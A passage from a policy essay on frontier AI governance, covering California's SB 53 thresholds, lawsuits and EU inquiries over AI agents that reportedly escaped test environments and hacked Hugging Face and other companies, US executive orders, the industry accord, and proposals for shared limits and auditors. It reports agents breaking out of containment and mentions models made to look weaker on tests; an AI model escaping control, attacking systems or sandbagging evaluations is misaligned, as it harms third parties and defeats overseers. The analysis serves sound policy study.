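
In December 2026, Jared Kaplan cast doubt on that assumption in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that better methods had contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in capabilities, and that public estimates of the computing power used for Claude had typically been too high.

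Whether SB 53 covers those models depends partly on what counts towards the total. The statute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a basic model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Another 2 × 10^25 operations of training would raise the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the statute would cover the improved model.

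This prevents companies from avoiding the law by splitting training into stages. But the definition doesn't mention the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, or to train a large model that a smaller one learns from. A company could therefore pass much of a large model's ability to a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

If Kaplan counted the same way as the statute, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were not "frontier models" under California law, however capable they were. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, because a company qualifies by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. But several of the main duties depend on whether a given model is a frontier model. The company's framework has to cover its frontier models, and the reports that accompany a release are required only for those models. The law encourages companies to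 report critical safety incidents involving other models but does not require it.

Anthropic could keep assessing the smaller models under its voluntary policy and publishing system cards for them. But if it stopped, the attorney general would have little to enforce under SB 53. This is a good reason for a company to keep a voluntary framework with a wider scope than the law's, and OpenAI emphasizes that its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

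The EU's lower threshold covers more models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside California's definition but is well above the EU's threshold. More efficient training could also erase that margin. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by three quarters each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched with 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after, which is below both thresholds. The Commission could still designate such a model, while California would have to amend its law.

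To address part of this problem, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The legislature doesn't have to follow its advice. Lawmakers could lower the computing threshold, but that might also bring in less capable models from developers who use computing power less efficiently. They could use test scores instead, but companies might then have a reason to make their models look weaker in tests. Revenue is harder to manipulate, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

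### California's case against OpenAI

The first major enforcement case began with the Hugging Face breach. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its internal policies, missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

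OpenAI has not accepted this account. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), a spokesman said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit seemed to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. Other companies' accidents would not excuse OpenAI if it broke the law, but they may help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

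The first page of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, even though a charge that a developer ignored its own safety policies is close to what SB 53 was written for. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because unfair competition law also covers business practices that are illegal under other statutes. But it would have been an awkward basis for the main claim. The state might have had to prove that the escaped models were above the compute threshold and that OpenAI had broken a loosely worded framework, and it could have recovered at most $1 million per violation.

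The older laws also let the state seek more than fines, which are the only penalty SB 53 provides when a company breaks its framework. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works. An order to monitor every test could do much more than a fine to prevent another accident.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private group, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September. It used California's computer crime law because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The group also relied on another new Californian law, which bars AI developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

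That second law may matter for accidents like this. Without it, OpenAI could have argued that nobody at the company chose to attack Hugging Face. The computer crime law still requires the group to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and a court might decide that a company can't knowingly do something it failed to notice its models doing.

### Europe and the research exemption

The Commission has not yet fined a company over a frontier model. On 4 December 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

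By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the company puts it on the market. This exemption could arguably cover the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The exemption has a sensible purpose, to let researchers experiment without first completing paperwork designed for products.

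But the Act doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real computers belonging to another company. The Commission could argue that the test stopped being laboratory research once the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could answer that a real-world test must be planned, and that an accident doesn't turn laboratory research into one. The lawyers' reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but it would put some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development outside the Commission's authority.

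Because both companies signed the Code and sell models in the EU, the Commission may also be able to ask whether the accidents reveal weaknesses in how the companies manage the risks of those models. For example, an escape during research might show that a company had underestimated abilities that its released models share.

California's SB 53 has no comparable exemption. It covers risks from developing, storing and releasing a frontier model, and requires frameworks to address internal use. Its weakness in a case like this is its narrow definition of an incident. The EU takes a broader view of serious harm but may be unable to act when the harm comes from research.

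### The case for SB 53 as a source of evidence

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way out of the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the technical knowledge, and makes them disclose evidence about how those precautions work. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better laws.

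On this view, letting companies write different frameworks is useful. If one company tests its models every three months and another tests whenever performance jumps, California can compare the results before making either rule compulsory. The law also covers large developers that would never have volunteered a framework. Because a system card can serve as the required report, companies can no longer stop publishing, for models above the threshold, the information that critics used to challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

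The defence depends on the state receiving useful evidence and being able to check it. SB 53 makes companies send summaries, but they write these themselves, and the law doesn't require an independent evaluator. When California wanted details of OpenAI's accidents, it had to use subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that it got "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. That is one side's account in a lawsuit, but if it is accurate, the state still depends heavily on what a company chooses to reveal.

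Singer and colleagues want California to go beyond SB 53 by building up its capacity for evaluation, making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. One of them has since taken a job at Anthropic, and another at the California office that receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, now works at OpenAI. These jobs are a reason to want the state's evidence to be public, though they don't make the argument wrong, and people with this expertise have few other places to work.

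Incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption protects security details and may encourage companies to be frank, but it leaves outside researchers with only a yearly summary that combines incidents and omits company names. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing these summaries in 2027. If companies report only what the law defines as a critical safety incident, most of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI is said to have admitted may never appear in the summaries.

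## Why have government schemes for frontier AI kept changing?

SB 53 will stay in force until California repeals it or Congress overrides it. Federal policy on frontier AI is much easier to undo because, since 2023, it has consisted mainly of executive orders, requests to Congress and voluntary agreements. A president can cancel an order with a signature, and a company can leave an agreement without breaking any law.

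### From Biden's order to the fight over state laws

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, three months after the first White House pledges. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have, and Biden's used one of them to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and share their safety test results. This made some of the companies' promises mandatory. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, as Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes, and the revocation ended these requirements.

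CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in American state bills to Biden's order, so California still uses a computing threshold to decide which models to regulate, even though the federal government has dropped that test.

The new administration wanted fewer AI rules, but states kept writing them. A president can't make federal law override state law, which is called preemption, by executive order alone. Preemption requires an act of Congress or an agency using authority that Congress gave it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, then dropped the moratorium.

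The administration then looked for ways to put pressure on states. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 suggested that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. An executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither step repeals a state law, but a state that fears a lawsuit or the loss of a grant may write a weaker one. In March 2026 the White House went back to Congress and recommended a light national law that would override state AI laws, including future ones.

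The case for a single national law is fairly strong. New York and California already set different deadlines for companies to report an accident, and a model released in one state is usually available in all of them. But the value of preempting state laws depends on what replaces them. If Congress had overridden SB 53 without replacing it, California would have lost the power to fine developers for ignoring their own frameworks. CSIS argues that Congress should learn from the state laws instead of treating them as obstacles. States continued to legislate regardless, and Illinois had approved its own law by June 2026.

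### The order Trump shelved and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems by itself. This alarmed the second Trump administration, which had spent more than a year arguing against AI regulation. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which powerful models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, this was the first time the administration had explored a government review of models before release.

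Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier AI on 21 May but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed an order twelve days later. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the shelved draft as nearly identical to the signed order, but the government's access to a model was cut from 90 days to at most 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

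Most of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems against hackers. It told officials to design a review of frontier models that would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials and using a classified set of tests of the model's hacking ability.
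3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

The developer can decline at any point. The order forbids using this section to create a licensing requirement or any other mandatory permission, and it gives officials no power to delay a model that worries them. Crossing the order's threshold leads only to an optional inspection, unlike crossing the threshold in an if-then commitment.

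The order's threshold is also narrow because the tests measure only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was bad at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A public list of the attacks that worry the NSA would help attackers, and a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold. But outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has set a sensible threshold or changed it. Suppose the invented biology company had kept its 50 percent threshold secret. It could raise the threshold to 75 percent after a bad result and still announce that its models had passed.

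A voluntary review can still put pressure on a company. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. A company that sells to federal agencies might find it hard to refuse their requests, even when it is formally free to do so.

The government can also compel a company, and it did so ten days after Trump signed the order, which left safety reviews before release voluntary. On 12 June, according to CSIS, it issued an export control directive that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens, and so for most of the world's potential users. The administration has chosen to leave reviews voluntary despite having this power, though it would probably need Congress to make them compulsory for every developer.

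### A rulebook that stayed private

The order gave officials 60 days to design the review. On 4 August the administration presented the design at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) pieced together some of its contents from other reports and from people familiar with the process.

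The framework reportedly covers models that have state-of-the-art abilities, pose a risk to national security and are closed-source, meaning outsiders can't download their weights. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A mixture of officials, rather than a single agency, would run the reviews.

The framework appears to exclude models with downloadable weights. Some people think this helps smaller developers, who will face fewer hurdles as they try to catch up. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, although a voluntary American review was never likely to include them.

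Under one reported rule, a company's own employees could make only limited use of a model during the review, while it sat in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. The Hugging Face breach showed why such limits matter, since OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. But companies reportedly have to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. By then staff may have been using the model for months, so the restriction would come after much of the internal risk had passed.

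The secrecy drew complaints both from people who want stricter rules and from people who want lighter ones. ARI, an advocacy group that thinks SB 53 asks too little, called the framework the rulebook for protecting the public and wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Both can be right, because a secret rule can be too weak for one company and too harsh for another. Outsiders would not see either problem, and officials could rewrite the rule without their knowledge.

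The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already provided a second channel for testing. It had tested GPT-5.3-Codex and had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. CSIS reports that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. These agreements are voluntary too.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

By early August, Meta had become the third major developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.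 Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

The document starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. It then has four points:

1. The company sets up strong internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, both in training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking into systems.
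2. An internal team gets the authority to make sure those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether they work.
4. A committee of the company's board reviews the reports from the internal and external auditors.

Three of these four points concern who checks the company's work, the area where published frameworks have fallen furthest short of what is already possible. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind and Meta poorly on governance and Anthropic highest, so a working audit and a board committee with real authority would be a bigger change at Google DeepMind and Meta than at Anthropic. Anthropic had already chosen Accenture for outside safety evaluations ten days before the signing (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*).

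The four points of the 2026 accord do not specify what a company should do if the auditor finds something alarming. They include no capability threshold and no duty to pause. On the central question of when to stop, the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of two years earlier, in which companies promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

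Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mutual policing would be valuable because, in the game from the section on Anthropic's rewrite, each company can safely hold back only if it can check that the other is doing the same. But the four points have each company police itself, with help from an auditor it hires, and don't let Anthropic and xAI inspect each other.

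Trump called the accord "morally binding". In practice, a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which could be a serious threat if the company depends on federal contracts or export permissions. But that threat depends on what this president wants, and on the day of the signing he promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

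Supporters see the accord as a sensible first stage. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quote both in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* and note that companies were already doing some of what they had just promised.

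The accord leaves room for a law: it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Its defenders can reasonably say that it would be foolish to write audits into law before anyone has tried them. That defence depends on the audits happening, and for two months the accord had no dates.

### Deadlines and auditors

The White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to oversee its AI policy. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December, it met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

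| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Create an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and schedule for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

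These dates are an improvement, because in January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But their order is odd. The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will audit against. The board committees only have to "aim" to meet, and, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

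The accord also doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor. One firm might ask for three months and full access to a company's test records, while another offers to finish in two weeks from a written summary. The second firm will be cheaper and less likely to find problems, but a company that hires it will still meet the deadline.

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Another auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that proper rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both would probably gain business from such rules, but buyers have an obvious reason to prefer lenient audits, and the accord does nothing to stop them from choosing them.

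### Why Congress has not passed a law

A statute would be much harder to withdraw than an order or an accord. But Trump opposes federal legislation on frontier AI, and a bill needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Congress is also divided. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House AI task force's recommendations and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball.

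Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 show how widely people disagree. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the ban would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

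A bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress until Politico published it in October is at the other end. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

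The two bills differ on who has to prove what. The ban would prohibit developers from building certain systems at all, while Anthropic's draft would let them release a model unless the government persuaded a judge that disaster was close. That test is very hard to meet for a risk nobody knows how to measure, and the government might have to rely on evidence the company controls. But a ban on "precursor" traits requires someone to say exactly which traits lead to superintelligence, and a wrong guess could outlaw useful systems while missing the dangerous one.

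Other bills fall between them, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would create a federal framework under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Trump's June order instead gave the key decision to the NSA.

Even a compromise might do less than it appears to. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require CAISI testing before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, CAISI needs all 30 for each model, and it has staff to test only two at a time. If four companies each submit a model in the same week, two of those models could legally be released untested.

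Legal definitions can also take years to settle. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. A frontier AI law would face the same difficulty with technology that changes faster. This is the best argument for trying voluntary schemes first, but it is weaker because those schemes have not lasted long enough for lawmakers to learn from them.

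### What became of the Seoul commitments

The international schemes have changed too. The Seoul commitments made the next summit their deadline, so they relied on governments still caring about safety frameworks by then. France hosted that summit in February 2025 as the AI Action Summit rather than a safety summit, and India called the 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. CSIS describes a shift at these events from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and AI adoption. Over the same period, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became CAISI.

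No government formally cancelled the Seoul commitments, and several companies published their first frameworks because of them, or at least in time for the deadline. But companies that missed the deadline faced little pressure from a summit with other priorities. The process meant to enforce the commitments has not lasted as well as the idea of a published framework, which American states and the EU have since written into their own rules. But SB 53 lets each company decide whether to repeat the strictest part of the Seoul text, the promise to stop.

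Governments have also begun to deal with each other directly. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump played down the agreement within a week. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he told reporters, according to Rugaber and colleagues.

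## What would make commitments harder to abandon?

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies' scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher recalls, they reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that cut into returns. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If Hermle and Leicht were right about the cause, better drafting won't stop companies from abandoning their next promise. A remedy has to make abandoning a promise less profitable or give the decision to someone other than the company.

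### When companies face the same choice again

In the game from the section on Anthropic's rewrite, each company scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both go ahead. A company that goes ahead alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 1. If they play once, both have a reason to go ahead. But real developers face the same choice with every new model, so a company that cheats now may end up worse off later.

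Suppose each company holds back until it notices that the other has gone ahead, and from then on always goes ahead itself. Suppose also that a company gives the next round a weight of w compared with the present one, the round after that w², and so on. Then

value of always holding back = 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

value of cheating = 4 + 2w + 2w² + … = 4 + 2w / (1 − w)

Holding back is at least as good if w ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 0.5, so a company will keep its word if it cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one.

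This assumes that the other company notices the cheating after one round. If it takes three rounds, the cheater scores 4 three times before dropping to 2, and the condition becomes w³ ≥ 0.5, so w must be at least about 0.79. For a company with w = 0.6, holding back is worth 7.5, while cheating is worth 7 if the other company notices after one round and 8.9 if it takes three. The company would therefore keep its promise only if the other company notices cheating after one round.

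Alternatively, w can be read as the chance of another round. The last column below then shows how many rounds, counting the present one, a company must expect to play for holding back to be worth it.

| Rounds before the other company notices | Smallest w that keeps the agreement stable | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 18 |

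Slow detection of violations undermines agreements, and so does a belief that the race is nearly over. A company that expects to automate AI research next year and stay ahead permanently has little reason to fear what its rivals do afterwards. Repeated interaction also doesn't help with the developers who worried Karnofsky, because the threat of a race doesn't deter a company that would rather race than wait.

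Outsiders currently have few ways to notice cheating, since a training run is private until the company mentions it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests they might monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A company that secretly sped up would probably have to change at least one of these.

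But an evaluator may see the evidence and still not know what it means. METR wrote of its assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. A competitor would know less than either, so it might miss real cheating or abandon the agreement over a false alarm.

Companies also don't want to show competitors the most useful evidence, as Anthropic's redactions made clear. The same evaluator could instead work inside each company and tell the others only whether that company had kept its promise. The companies would have to trust the evaluator a great deal.

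### Shared limits and slower progress

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already called for shared safety principles among leading developers. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed more specifically that companies adopt "common limits", with each promising not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This if-then commitment would set the same condition for every company.

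The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Pachocki published the trend in OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

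Loss is useful as a shared measure because it is a number that a company knows at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning has taught the model to write code or solve science problems. According to Kaplan, it can also help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he warns that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could get around a limit on loss by stopping pretraining just short of it and putting the saved computing power into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would have missed the work that most worried OpenAI. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests, which should help.

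On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out the wider idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and let the limits rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

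That is a strong statement, but nobody could yet show that a company had broken it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the first check, which is meant to concern how well people can monitor a model. An agreement would also need to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. Without those details, each company would interpret the limit for itself, as OpenAI did with its rule on GPT-5.3-Codex.

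Anthropic's proposals concern how fast AI advances more than how capable it becomes. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) also draws this distinction between the two companies. Amodei announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He wants to prevent each new model from immediately improving the next, and to give people time to study it first. He acknowledged that 14 days is much shorter than the more than 60 days he discussed elsewhere in the essay.

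Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic has given up a significant part of any lead it had without an agreement that others would follow.

With a speed limit, companies don't have to agree on how intelligent is too intelligent. But a speed limit may be harder to check than a perplexity limit. An evaluator can test a model after it crosses a perplexity limit. If a company uses a new model for research on day five, the only evidence is in its internal records, so somebody has to be watching those.

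### The law on competitors who cooperate

A court may view an agreement among competitors to slow down like any other agreement to restrict supply. In September 2026, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

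So far the companies haven't got that support. They asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, as indicated by the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

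AI companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption to work together on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. For example, the Justice Department could issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement.

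One of these experts warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' defence of its ban on competitive bidding, which was that low bids would lead to unsafe work. Sharing test methods or reporting accidents therefore seems much safer legally than agreeing when to release a model, although only an agreement on release timing would solve the companies' dilemma.

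If each company adopted the limits individually, as Pachocki suggests, the legal risk might be lower, but each would be free to withdraw. A government could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. Karpf (2026) has another reason to prefer this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

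### Developers outside the agreement

Even a legal, well-monitored American agreement would not cover companies in other countries, such as the Chinese developers of open-weight models. Suppose, for illustration, that the best of these companies is three months behind the American leaders.

If the leading American companies stopped development and their Chinese competitors continued at the same pace, the gap would close in about three months. If the American companies slowed to half speed, it would close in about six. The competitors might also slow down if they depend on copying the leaders' methods, but that is too uncertain to rely on. A gap that small would be a fair argument against a long pause by American companies alone, but a much weaker one against a few weeks of extra testing.

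Amodei proposes coordinating with China where possible while keeping chip export controls to preserve the American lead. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, had put an international agreement before serious domestic rules in its *AI 2040: Plan A*. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it accepts that starting with domestic rules may be good. Those rules could also give American negotiators a tested way to check compliance, which they would need in any agreement with China.

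### Standards from an independent body

A nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules that auditors check American companies against, so the companies don't write their own. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. Gallagher wants a similar arrangement for frontier AI.

Having an independent body set the rules would most directly address frameworks that require little. If the body required two weeks of outside attacks on any model that might help make a biological weapon, the invented company from the first section could not substitute "appropriate testing". The body could also explain what its rules meant. OpenAI could have asked it whether the safeguards for internal use applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and received an answer before the release.

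Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which the government would decide what results it wanted and private bodies would compete to develop the best methods of achieving them. The government would license and oversee these bodies. One body might require frequent attacks on a model's safeguards, while another might rely more on monitoring the model's users. Each could change its methods much faster than a legislature could amend a law.

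For this to work, the government has to be able to tell which bodies are doing well, which is difficult for catastrophes. Suppose it sets the limit used earlier, of one added biological attack a century. A body that met the limit exactly would have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without an attack. A careless body that allowed five times that risk would still have about a 61 percent chance, so a clean record would be weak evidence that a body was meeting the limit. Developers would also have an incentive to choose the careless body if it was cheaper.

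The government would have to judge the bodies by more frequent events, such as near misses and successful attacks on safeguards in tests. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI calls for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents, which could provide some of this information. An independent body would also need experts who understand the latest models, and many of them work for the companies it would write rules for. Accounting has the same problem to some extent, but accountants know what they are trying to measure.

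### Limits on rewriting the rules

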